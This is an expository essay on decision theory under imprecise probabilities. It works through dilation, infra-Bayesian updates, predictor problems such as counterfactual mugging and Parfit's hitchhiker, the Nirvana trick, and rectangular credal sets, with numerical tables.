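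Roger White's 2010 objection concerns belief more than choice. In his example, someone who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The agent has no idea whether the claim is true. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so the agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. This is the two-coin example with the truth of the claim in place of X.

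White argues that the agent learns nothing from the toss about whether the claim is true, and seems to learn nothing about whether the coin landed heads. But after the toss the two questions have the same answer, so the agent must have the same attitude to both. If it began with 1/2 for heads and the interval from 0 to 1 for the claim, one of these must change. White's solution is that the agent should have given the claim a probability of 1/2 from the beginning, by the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. With t fixed at 1/2, neither answer changes the probability of heads or of the claim.

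In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey strengthens the objection with van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that an agent's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs it expects to have later. The agent in White's story can foresee that it will assign heads the whole interval, so the principle requires it to do so now. But it also knows that the coin is fair, which requires it to assign heads a probability of 1/2. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise beliefs must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the rational beliefs in this case are precise.

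Topey argues against James Joyce, who defends what Topey calls the orthodox treatment. Joyce accepts the widening and gives up White's claim that the toss has no bearing on heads. His reply is easier to follow with an image from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, which pictures a credal set as a committee where each distribution represents one member's opinions. A member with t = 0.9 thinks that "match" raises the probability of heads to 0.9 and "differ" lowers it to 0.1. A member with t = 0.1 thinks the reverse. All but one of the members regard the answer as strong or weak evidence about Y, but they disagree about its direction. The agent has learned something whose relevance to the coin depends on a question it cannot answer, but it has not learned that the coin was unfair.

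Pedersen and Wheeler reach a similar diagnosis from the 1993 theorems. If the agent knows that an event is stochastically independent of every possible answer, the answers cannot dilate it. They argue that the most striking examples seem mysterious because their presentation equivocates about which events are independent. In the coin example, Y is independent of X, and X is independent of the answer, since the probability that X landed heads is t both before and after "match". These two facts make it easy to assume that Y is also independent of the answer, but it is not unless X is fair.

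They add that "independent" has several meanings, which are equivalent for a single distribution but can differ for a set. An answer is epistemically irrelevant to a claim if conditioning on it leaves the claim's probability unchanged. For a set, the range of probabilities can stay the same while the probabilities given by individual members change. Take an agent that is completely ignorant about two coins, including any link between them. The first coin's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after the agent sees the second coin, even though many members of the set make the coins strongly correlated. An unchanged range therefore doesn't establish independence, although an unchanged probability does for a single distribution.

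Their comparison case goes back to Walley. A fair coin is tossed twice, and the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. It may even be certain to repeat the first result or certain to reverse it. Seeing the second toss then leaves the agent ignorant about the first, which few people find puzzling. But this example has the same numbers as White's. The probability that both tosses land heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and so can the probability in White's example that Y lands heads and the coins match.

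This answers the charge that dilation is a mistake about evidence. The agent still loses 0.1, however, because it will take the 0.4 even if it understands why its probabilities widened.

Bradley and Steele take up the remaining problem in two papers. *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether an agent could avoid or reduce dilation by changing its update rule, or by adopting only credal states in which dilation cannot occur. In the coin example, the second strategy would require the agent to rule out every X that favours heads, rule out every X that favours tails, or insist that X is fair, with no evidence for any of these. Likelihood-based changes to the update rule have no effect here, because "match" has the same probability whatever the bias of X.

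Bradley and Steele's second paper, *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. They acknowledge that much depends on how an agent approaches a sequence of decisions, and they prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. The maximin rule combined with generalized Bayes requires this, since the agent would strictly rather pay 0.05 than hear whether the coins match.

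Levi's rule of E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one member of the set. Bradley discusses the rule in a thesis that also defends imprecise probabilities against the charge of dilation. Before the answer, the bet is worth more than the sure payment of 0.4 under every member, so only the bet is allowed. After "match", the bet is best if t is above 0.4 and the sure payment is best if t is below 0.4, so both are allowed. The rule then lets the agent keep its plan, in which case it loses nothing by listening, but gives it no reason to do so. An agent that fears it will abandon the plan may choose not to listen.

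### Ignoring the answer

A more radical response is to disregard some evidence. Pedersen and Wheeler describe two versions. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability excludes strict dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which conflicts with conditioning by Bayes' rule. In 2004, Grünwald and Halpern proposed a principle for deciding whether updating a claim on a piece of evidence is worthwhile in expectation. Pedersen and Wheeler object that the principle requires probabilities about probabilities, which are hard to interpret.

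In a later paper, *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) treat a worst-case decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set. They compare two games that differ in what the bookie knows when he picks. On their account, an agent's plans conflict with its later choices because the two belong to different games.

In the coin example, suppose the bookie has to choose X's bias before anyone tosses the coins. Whatever he picks, betting that Y lands heads, whichever answer comes, wins half the time, so the agent can secure 0.5. If he may instead choose after learning whether the coins match, he picks an X that always lands tails if they match and one that always lands heads if they differ, and the bet never wins. An agent that conditions and takes a new worst case after each answer is protecting itself against this second bookie,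 whose choice is impossible if X already has a fixed bias when the coins land.

Against the first bookie, the best plan is to ignore the answer and always bet on Y. Grünwald and Halpern characterize the important special cases in which the best worst-case rule either ignores the information or conditions on it, and they emphasize the role of rectangular sets. The coin set is not rectangular, since the same t fixes the probability of heads after both answers.

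An agent that always ignored such answers would sometimes do worse. Suppose it knows that X lands heads with probability at least 0.8. Betting on Y after "match" and taking 0.4 after "differ" now has an expected payoff of at least 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6, whereas betting on Y regardless still has an expected payoff of 0.5. By planning in advance, the agent can use the same calculation to decide when to use the answer and when to ignore it.

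### The infra-Bayesian update on the two coins

An infra-Bayesian agent makes that calculation as part of its update, through the off-branch payoff. Suppose the answer is "match", and let an option pay r if Y landed heads and s if it landed tails. Let the agent's plan pay u on heads and v on tails in the case where the answer would have been "differ". The expected payoff of the whole plan is

1/2 × [t × (r + v) + (1 − t) × (s + u)],

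so its worst case is half of the smaller of r + v and s + u. If X always lands heads, the agent's result depends on Y landing heads after "match" and tails after "differ". If X always lands tails, it depends on the other two combinations. A payoff for heads after one answer therefore hedges a payoff for heads after the other.

The relative probability of "match" is 1/2 for any u and v, because a payoff of 1 on both sides of Y raises both sums by 1. The update formula then gives the new value of the option as

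min(r + v, s + u) − min(u, v).

The next table applies this to four plans. The last two columns give the values of the bet on heads and of the sure 0.4 after "match".

| Plan after "differ" | (u, v) | What remains after "match" | Bet on heads | Sure 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | (1, 0) | certainty of heads | 1 | 0.4 |
| Toss another fair coin to choose between the bet and 0.4 | (0.7, 0.2) | ((1, 0), 0) and ((0, 1), 1/2), with their mixtures | 0.5 | 0.4 |
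| Take 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | every distribution over heads and tails | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bet on tails | (0, 1) | certainty of tails | 0 | 0.4 |

If the plan bets on heads in both cases, the agent keeps it, and the dilated interval shrinks to certainty that Y landed heads. If X always lands tails, the bet would have won after "differ", so the agent stores the value b = 1 for this possibility, which makes up for any loss it can suffer now. The worst case is therefore an X that always lands heads. The bet would then have earned nothing after "differ", so the whole value of the plan depends on the "match" branch, where such an X guarantees that Y landed heads too.

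By symmetry, the same agent is certain of heads if it hears "differ". In the urn version, the agent is less ignorant and the effect is weaker. Either announcement leaves a single distribution, in which heads has probability 5/8, the top of the dilated range.

If the plan takes the 0.4 after "differ", the whole interval comes back after "same". This happens whenever the payoff after "differ" is constant, because when u = v, only the smaller of r and s matters. Every member of the set then gives the same probability to the answer and the same payoff outside it, and under that condition the infra-Bayesian rule and generalized Bayes coincide. The bet on heads is worth 0, so the agent takes the 0.4. By symmetry it also takes the 0.4 after "differ", so the plan of always taking 0.4 is as stable as the plan of always betting.

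These are the two plans the agent would stick to, and they are worth 0.4 and 0.5 in advance. A plan that bets after only one answer is worth 0.2, so, as in Diffractor's coin game, the agent cannot get from the worse plan to the better one by changing one response at a time. If a randomized plan would have bet after "differ" with probability q and otherwise taken the sure payment, then u − v is q, the bet after "match" is worth q, and the agent bets exactly when q exceeds 0.4.

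The trap also works in the other direction. If we replace the 0.4 with a sure 0.99 that the agent can take after either answer, always taking it is worth 0.99, while always betting on heads is worth 0.5. But an agent that has settled on always betting values the bet at 1 after either answer, so it refuses the 0.99 both times. Taking the 0.99 after only one answer would lower the plan's worst case from 0.5 to 0.495. The agent with the dilated interval always takes the 0.99 and does almost twice as well.

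An infra-Bayesian agent that starts from its best plan has no reason to avoid the answer. Hearing the answer still lets it follow any plan it could have followed otherwise, because it can respond the same way to everything it hears. Its best plan with the answer is therefore at least as good in advance as its best plan without it. For the two coins and the 0.4, both plans are worth 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between hearing the answer and not hearing it.

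The puzzle about foreseeable beliefs remains in another form. Before the answer, the agent that always bets gives heads a probability of 1/2, yet it knows that its updated set will give heads a probability of 1 whichever answer it hears. If these beliefs are read as opinions about Y, they violate van Fraassen's principle more flagrantly than the dilated interval does. They make sense as a scale for comparing options while the rest of the plan stays fixed, but on that reading White's opponents still have no answer to how confident the agent should be that the coin landed heads.

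Dilation shrinks if the agent can put even rough weights on X's bias. The agent can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal parts and treat each part as a separate hypothesis with weight 1/n, while remaining ignorant of t within each part. If the plan pays a constant after "differ", each hypothesis gives "match" a relative probability of 1/2, so the weights stay the same after the answer. The bet on heads is then worth the average of the lowest t in each part, which is 1/2 − 1/(2n). This is 0 with one part, as before, 1/4 with two, 0.4 with five, and 5/12 (about 0.417) with six. An agent with six such hypotheses that had planned to take the 0.4 after both answers would therefore switch to the bet after hearing either one, and arrive at the best plan.

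## Updating when the observation depends on the agent's policy

In the urn and coin games, the agent's plans could not change the balls in the urn or how the coins fell. But an agent's plans can affect its environment when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. Aryal and colleagues give the examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system. In such cases, even an agent with a single prior can make a plan and then abandon it after conditioning by Bayes' rule.

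Counterfactual mugging is a standard example. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would pay on heads. On a scale where losing $100 is 0 and gaining $10,000 is 1, breaking even is 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Planning to pay is worth 0.5, since the agent gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Planning to refuse is worth 0.0099, so the agent should plan to pay. But once the coin has landed heads, paying earns 0 and refusing earns 0.0099, so an agent that conditions on heads refuses.

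This agent has no Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian agent normally keeps its plan after updating because the off-branch value is the same for each plan it compares, so it cancels. Here the agent makes no choice on tails, but the tails branch contributes 0.5 to the value of paying and only 0.005 to the value of refusing. The off-branch value doesn't cancel because it depends on the action the agent is about to take.

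### Belief functions and their update

Kosoy and Appel describe such problems with a belief function, which assigns to each policy a set of a-measures over whole histories of actions and observations. In counterfactual mugging, each policy's set contains a single ordinary probability distribution. If the agent's policy is to pay, the histories "heads, then pays" and "tails, then receives $10,000" each have probability 1/2. If its policy is to refuse, the histories "heads, then refuses" and "tails, then receives nothing" each have probability 1/2.

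One consistency condition is that policies that differ only at a very late time must have nearly the same sets. A predictor that rewards the agent today if it will cooperate for the next hundred rounds satisfies this condition, but one that rewards it only if it will cooperate forever does not, because a change of policy in the remote future would alter what happens today. Kosoy and Appel need the condition to prove that a best policy exists.

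To update a belief function, the agent needs the observed history, the off-branch payoff g, and its policy everywhere except after that history. It combines each possible continuation c with this partial policy to get a complete policy, then applies the raw update to the set that the belief function assigns to that policy. The result is a new belief function, which assigns a set to each continuation.

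The agent normalizes all these sets together. Let h_c(f; g) be the worst-case expectation under continuation c if the observed history pays f and everything else pays g. The agent subtracts the smallest value of h_c(0; g) over all continuations, and divides by

D = (largest h_c(1; g)) − (smallest h_c(0; g)).

In counterfactual mugging, the stored values are 1/2 for paying and 1/202 (about 0.005) for refusing. After heads but before normalization, paying is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and refusing is worth about 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, the same as in advance. The largest h_c(1; g) is 1, for paying, and the smallest h_c(0; g) is 1/202, for refusing, so D = 1 − 1/202 = 201/202. After normalization, paying is worth 100/201 and refusing 1/201.

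Heads has probability 1/2 under either policy, but its relative probability D is about 0.995. This is possible because the two terms in D come from different policies. With a single credal set, the relative probability could not fall outside the range of the event's probabilities. Kosoy and Appel advise reading D as a scale factor rather than a true probability.

Normalizing each continuation's set separately would make the agent dynamically inconsistent again. It would subtract the whole stored 0.5 for paying and the whole stored 0.005 for refusing. After dividing by 1/2, it would value paying at 0 and refusing at 0.0099, the same values it would get by conditioning on heads. If it subtracts the same number and uses the same divisor for every continuation, the consistency proof holds as it does without predictors.

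The same update handles two other well-known problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Appel worked through a version in which the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Surviving without paying is worth 0.5, surviving and paying 0.4, and dying 0.

In XOR blackmail, the agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and predicts the agent perfectly writes a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. He sends the letter only if this is true. Let the agent's utility be 1 if it loses nothing, 0.999 if it loses $1,000, and 0 if it loses $1 million.

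| Problem and observation | Answer | Probability of the observation | Reward after it | Stored value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, coin lands heads | pay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | refuse | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Hitchhiker, alive in the city | pay | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.396 |
| | refuse | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Blackmail, letter arrives | pay | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.989 |
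| | refuse | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The total is the probability times the reward, plus the stored value. An agent that conditions on the observation separately for each answer compares only the rewards in the fourth column. It refuses the mugger, refuses the driver and pays the blackmailer, departing from its best plan each time.

In the mugging, the agent's choice depends on the stored value. In the hitchhiker problem, no value is stored because the agent dies if the driver leaves it behind, so the choice depends on the weights. An agent that will refuse to pay is rarely in the city, so its measure there has a total of only 0.01. Both the weights and the stored value matter in the blackmail problem. An agent that will not pay rarely gets the letter, and most of its value comes from the case in which it has no termites and gets no letter.

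Kosoy and Appel prove a general result of this kind for sets of environments that may react to the agent's policy, subject to the condition on late changes. The belief function built from such a set ranks policies by their worst case over the set. If the set has only one environment, the agent behaves as updateless decision theory recommends, choosing the policy that is best as judged at the start and following it whatever happens. They add that this assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis about the problem. Whether it could learn that hypothesis from experience is a separate question.

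### The Nirvana trick

A belief function describes what happens under each whole policy. Most reinforcement learning models instead describe an environment that responds to one action at a time and depends on what the agent does, but not on what it would have done. Diffractor's third requirement for the theory was that it should also be able to use sets of such environments to handle predictors.

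The solution is to treat the prediction as unknown to the agent. The agent's set of environments contains one for each policy that the predictor might have predicted. If the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to an imaginary state called Nirvana, where its reward is infinite. An agent that judges policies by their worst case can then ignore every environment in which it has some chance of breaking the prediction, so the worst case is one where the prediction is correct.

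In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Without Nirvana, the worst case for either choice is that the opaque box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes to get $1,000 rather than nothing. With Nirvana, the agent can ignore cases where the prediction is false. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1 million and taking both is still worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

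Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent also finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperforms agents built on classical decision theories. They contrast this with a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues, which shows that learning agents that estimate the value of each action can, in such environments, settle only on ratifiable policies. These are policies whose actions look best once the environment expects them. Taking only the opaque box is not ratifiable, because an agent that expects the box to be full would do better to take both.

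The trick depends on the agent's pessimism. An agent that judged options by their best case would seek out Nirvana. Appel notes that such an agent would need the opposite, a terrible outcome for acting against the prediction.

Infinite rewards also complicate the update, because if Nirvana is possible on a branch that did not happen, the agent would have to add an infinite amount to b. Kosoy and Appel's first version discards such a-measures before updating. They later preferred to have Nirvana give a reward of 1, the highest ordinary reward, forever. Appel also came to regard the Nirvana trick as less artificial than it first appeared, because it follows from the most direct way of converting a hypothesis about the whole world, which treats the agent's actions as facts like any other, into one that takes those actions as an input.

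Gelb's 2025 formulation has the same effect without an extra state. It uses losses instead of rewards and allows the total probability of all histories to be less than 1. When the agent acts against the prediction, the probability of that history disappears, and Gelb interprets the missing amount as the probability of a logical contradiction. Missing probability adds no loss, so if rewards are 1 minus losses, it counts as a reward of 1, the same as Nirvana in the later version. As an a-measure, a measure m that is missing an amount q becomes the pair (m, q), so the agent adds all the missing probability to b.

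In counterfactual mugging, the agent now has two environments, one for each prediction. After heads, it stores 0.5 if the predictor expected it to pay and 0.005 if he expected it to refuse. These values now depend on the prediction rather than on the answer the agent is about to give.

| Agent's answer | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
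| refuse | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

When the answer contradicts the prediction, the 0.5 probability of heads is missing and counts at full reward. The worst case for each answer is the correct prediction, so the agent again values paying at 0.5 and refusing at about 0.01. If the agent pays, however, the value under the wrong prediction is only 0.005 higher than under the correct one. With a finite reward for breaking a prediction, the method works only if the agent is likely enough to get the opportunity to break it.

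### False predictions that the agent cannot expose

The hitchhiker rarely gets that opportunity. If the driver predicts that the agent will refuse, he takes it to the city only 1% of the time, by mistake. Let N be the reward for breaking a prediction. The values after the agent reaches the city are as follows.

| Agent's answer | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
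| refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, which are the correct values. If N is 1, paying is worth only 0.01. The agent still pays, but Appel points out that the values of paying and refusing are suspiciously close and that slightly different problems would produce the wrong choice. Suppose the agent could also walk out of the desert and end up with 0.05. Planning to ride and pay is really worth 0.396, but the agent values it at 0.01, so it walks. N would have to be at least 39.6 for the correct prediction to be the worst case for paying.

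If the driver never makes mistakes, no value of N is large enough. An agent that he expects to refuse stays in the desert, where it has no chance to prove him wrong. Its worst case is 0 whether it would pay or not, so it again prefers to walk. The translation into environments causes this failure, since the belief function still gives the right answer. If the agent's policy is to pay, it is certain to reach the city, which is worth 0.4. If its policy is to refuse, it is certain not to, and the update turns this distribution into the a-measure (0, 0). Refusing then has no weight in the city and no value stored elsewhere, and reaching the city does not make it a contradiction worth an infinite reward.

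The same thing happens in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see whether the large box is full. The predictor fills it only if he expects the agent to take that box alone when it is full. The best policy is to do so, which earns $1 million if he predicts correctly. But if he wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, he leaves the large box empty, and the agent never reaches the situation in which it would have acted against the prediction. In the worst case it therefore gets only $1,000, no more than if it had planned to take both boxes whether or not the large box was full.

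The difficulty disappears if the rules change slightly, so that the predictor leaves the large box empty only if he expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both if it is full. A false prediction would lead to an empty box, and the agent would show that the prediction was false by leaving the $1,000 behind. According to Appel, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent accepts a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, as a hitchhiker does by paying, but not when it accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation from arising.

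Pseudocausality separates the two kinds of problem. Gelb defines it for problems in which the probabilities of the observations depend on the agent's policy. Such a problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π that agrees with π* on every history that can occur under π is also optimal. This means that every suboptimal policy must differ from π* in some situation that can arise under that suboptimal policy.

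In Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver, an agent whose policy is to refuse to pay is always left in the desert. An agent that would have paid acts no differently there, but refusing is worse, so the problem is not pseudocausal. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because heads comes up half the time, and an agent that refuses then does something the optimal policy rules out. Kosoy and Appel's original condition applied to the belief function itself. It required that if an a-measure in one policy's set gives weight only to histories that are also possible under a second policy, the second policy's set must also contain it.

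Gelb proves that pseudocausality is sufficient if the agent faces the same problem repeatedly and discounts the future very little. As discounting goes to zero, the best value in the translated problem approaches that in the original, and any family of policies that becomes optimal for the translation also becomes optimal for the original.

The proof limits how often false predictions can hurt an agent that follows π* in every round. By pseudocausality, a false prediction can leave the agent worse off than a correct one only if there is some chance that the agent will prove it false. Each such prediction therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining probability, and the removed probability counts as a reward of 1 for the whole series of rounds. After enough harmful predictions, hardly any probability remains, so false predictions can lower the agent's value in only a small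 share of the rounds in a long series.

In the repeated hitchhiker problem with the 99% accurate driver, each trip starts afresh, whatever happened on the last. If the agent always plans to pay and the driver always expects it to refuse, the probability that it never proves him wrong in n trips is 0.99ⁿ. With N = 1, the policy is then worth 1 − 0.99ⁿ per trip. This is 0.01 for one trip and about 0.059 for six, which is more than the 0.05 from walking out. For a hundred trips it is about 0.63, which is above 0.396, so a driver who always expects a refusal is no longer the worst case.

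Repetition can also break a tie between policies. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem fills the box by mistake with a small probability ε when he expects the agent to take both, and let a reward of 1 stand for $1,001,000, the contents of both boxes. In a single round, taking both boxes and taking only the large box are worth the same. If the predictor makes the mistake, an agent that takes both gets a reward of 1, and so does an agent that takes only the large box, because it has broken the prediction. Over two rounds, an agent that takes both still gets the top reward only in rounds with a mistake, whereas an agent that takes only the large box gets it for both rounds if it breaks the prediction once. Taking only the large box is therefore better, and its value approaches that of the original problem as the number of rounds grows.

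The theorem does not help when the predictor is perfect and the agent can never expose a false prediction. Kosoy and Appel suggest keeping the belief function and giving up the translation, or assuming that the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intends. They also develop a third option that gives the agent an infinitesimal chance of exposing a false prediction, with an infinite reward if it does. Unlike the belief function, the translation gives the agent a model with states and transitions, and Appel thinks practical algorithms are more likely to come from models of that form.

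## Other ways to keep plans consistent

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plans by remembering the value they would have had if the news had been different. Economists have found several ways to do without this stored value. The agent can begin with a larger credal set, for which the generalized Bayes rule is consistent. It can condition only those members of its set that support its plan. It can also foresee which plans it would abandon and choose among the rest. In the urn example, only the second method preserves the plans the agent originally preferred.

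### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep consequentialism and ask which credal sets are compatible with it. Their agent knows in advance what kind of news it will get at each step. It ranks options by their worst case and ignores branches that its information has ruled out. They require that if two options give the same payoff now, and the agent would rank one at least as high as the other after every possible observation, it must also rank that one at least as high beforehand. They prove that the agent meets this requirement if and only if its credal set is rectangular and it updates by the generalized Bayes rule. The theorem assumes that every member of the set gives every possible observation a positive probability.

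To test whether a set is rectangular for news about E, take the probability of E from one member, the conditional probabilities inside E from another, and those outside E from a third. The distribution that combines them must also belong to the set. For a rectangular set, let m(f) be the lowest conditional expected payoff of f on E, and n(g) the lowest conditional expected payoff of g outside E. Then

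h(f; g) = min over q of [q × m(f) + (1 − q) × n(g)],

where q ranges over the possible probabilities of E. If q is always positive, raising m(f) raises the whole expression. The ranking of plans before the news is therefore the ranking by m(f), which is the one generalized Bayes gives after the news, and g cannot change it. An infra-Bayesian agent ranks options by h(f; g), so with a rectangular set it makes the same choices as an agent that uses generalized Bayes.

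The urn's set C is not rectangular. In C, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The smallest rectangular set that contains C allows every pairing of a value from the first range with a value from the second. It has four corners, two of which are the endpoints of C.

| Chance of "not yellow" | Chance of black after "not yellow" | Equivalent urn (black, red, yellow) |
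|---|---|---|
| 7/12 | 4/7 | 40, 30, 50 |
| 3/4 | 4/9 | 40, 50, 30 |
| 7/12 | 4/9 | 31.1, 38.9, 50 |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | 51.4, 38.6, 30 |

When yellow pays 1, the black plan is still worth 7/12, but the red plan falls from 2/3 to 4/7 because it now loses on as many as 51.4 balls. When yellow pays 0, the black plan is worth 7/27 (about 0.259) and the red plan 1/4. The agent therefore plans to bet on black in both games, and after "not yellow" it still prefers black, at 4/9 against 3/7. It is consistent, but it makes the same bets as an agent that starts from C and uses generalized Bayes, and differs only in having planned to make them. Measured by C, it loses the same 1/12 when yellow pays 1.

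Epstein and Schneider work through an urn of this kind and acknowledge that the enlargement reverses the original preference. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic when people have intuitive preferences about bets that the next piece of news will not settle. A bet on "red or yellow" is one example, since the agent will learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill (2020) instead attributes the conflict with such preferences to the usual formal statement of dynamic consistency, and argues that a more adequate statement removes it.

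The larger set also includes probability laws that the agent knows are wrong, because exactly 40 balls are black. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices. On this reading, the agent doesn't believe that 51 balls might be black, but it still chooses as if it did. If it must choose between a bet on black and a sure 0.3 before any news, it takes the 0.3, because it values the bet at 0.259. The bet's expected payoff is 1/3 for every urn in C, so the agent has chosen the option with the lower expected payoff.

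The enlargement is more drastic for the two coins in the dilation example. The smallest rectangular set lets the probability that Y landed heads after "match" vary independently of the probability after "differ". The agent therefore gives heads the whole interval from 0 to 1 even before it hears the answer, although it knows that Y is fair, and it plans to take the sure 0.4. Without the enlargement, the interval widens only after the answer.

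Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent is going to learn whether the ball is black, C is already rectangular, because "not black" has probability 2/3 under every member, but the enlarged set is not. An agent that builds a new set for each schedule of news would value a bet on black at 1/3 if it expected no announcement and at 7/27 if it expected to hear whether the ball is yellow. It would pay up to 2/27 to cancel the announcement, even if it had no choices to make afterwards.

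Enlarging the set preserves guarantees. The new set contains C, so a plan worth at least v under the new set earns at least v in expectation under every urn in C. But enlarging the set lowers the values of some plans more than others, so it can change which plan looks best.

A similar condition exists for the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent puts weights on the distributions and penalizes options whose expected payoff varies across them. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) characterize when such an agent can be both consistent and consequentialist, and find fewer such cases than one might expect.

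### Conditioning the distributions that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors unchanged and give up consequentialism instead. After learning E, their agent finds the chosen plan's supporters, which are the priors in the set under which that plan is at least as good as every available plan with the same outcomes outside E. The updated set must contain the Bayesian posterior of at least one supporter, r. It may also contain the posteriors of other priors in the original set, provided that the chosen plan's expected utility under each of them is at least as high as under r's posterior.

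The plan then remains optimal because its worst case in the new set is its value under r's posterior. No alternative does better under that posterior, so none has a better worst case. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a supporter always exists, and that every consistent rule whose new sets contain only posteriors of old members has this form.

When yellow pays 0 in the urn example, the agent plans to bet on black. The compositions that support this plan are those with at most 40 red balls, so the largest permitted set gives black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7. A bet on black is then worth 1/2 and a bet on red 3/7. When yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on red. The compositions that support this plan are those with at least 40 red balls, so black's probability lies between 4/9 and 1/2. A bet on red is then worth 1/2 and a bet on black 4/9. The agent therefore carries out its plan in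 both games. The infra-Bayesian posteriors give black a probability of 4/7 in the first game and 4/9 in the second. These are the ends of the two ranges farthest from 1/2, so Hanany and Klibanoff's conditions permit them as well.

The two ranges share one point, an even split between black and red, which would let the agent follow its plan in both games. Adding a third option removes this overlap, as the sure 0.55 did for the standard rules. Hanany and Klibanoff's version, "Hedge", pays 19/36 on black or red and leaves yellow's payoff and the best plans unchanged. The agent must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 to keep the black plan, and red at least 19/36 to keep the red plan. The first requirement leaves only urns with fewer than 36 red balls and the second only urns with more than 44, so no fixed subset of C keeps both plans.

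The new set must even depend on which other options are available. Suppose yellow pays 1/2 and the agent plans to take an option that pays 3/4 on black and 1/2 on red. The next table compares this option with two alternatives. The last column uses the two a-measures that remain after updating on "not yellow".

| Option | Pays on black | Pays on red | Worst case in advance | Infra-Bayesian value after the news |
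|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.6875 |
| More on black | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.580 | 0.6825 |
| More on red | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.580 | 0.6825 |

All three options pay more on black than on red, so after the news a credal set values them by the lowest probability it gives to black. If "more on black" is the only alternative, the agent keeps its plan only if this probability is at most 5/11. If "more on red" is the only alternative, the probability must be at least 6/11. Both the news and the chosen plan are the same in the two cases, so they cannot by themselves determine the agent's new set. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this is unavoidable for rules that return credal sets. The infra-Bayesian agent needs only one updated belief, because its two a-measures rank the chosen option above both alternatives. (If both alternatives were on offer, a fair coin toss between them would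 be worth 0.59 in advance, so the agent would have planned on that instead.)

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules can reverse the order of options the agent did not choose. For example, suppose yellow pays 0.1 and the agent can choose any payoffs a on black and b on red with 4a + 3b at most 2.9. One of its best plans is 0.5 on black and 0.3 on red. For the agent to keep this plan after updating, its lowest probability for black must be exactly 4/7. Otherwise it would want to move some of its stake from one colour to the other.

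One of the other options pays 0.4 on black and 0.3 on red, and was worth 0.25 before the news. Another pays 0.67 on black and nothing on red, and was worth about 0.248. After the news, the agent values them at about 0.357 and 0.383, which reverses their order. An infra-Bayesian agent values them at 0.375 and about 0.372, which keeps the original order.

No rule that returns credal sets can preserve the whole ranking, but Hanany and Klibanoff doubt that a rule should. They argue that an agent can only reverse a plan it has made, so a change in how it ranks the options it passed over never affects its behaviour. This argument works as long as the chosen option stays available. If someone withdrew it after the news, leaving only the other two, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would take the one it had ranked lower in advance. Their rules also assume that the agent chose its plan optimally, an assumption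 the infra-Bayesian rule does not make.

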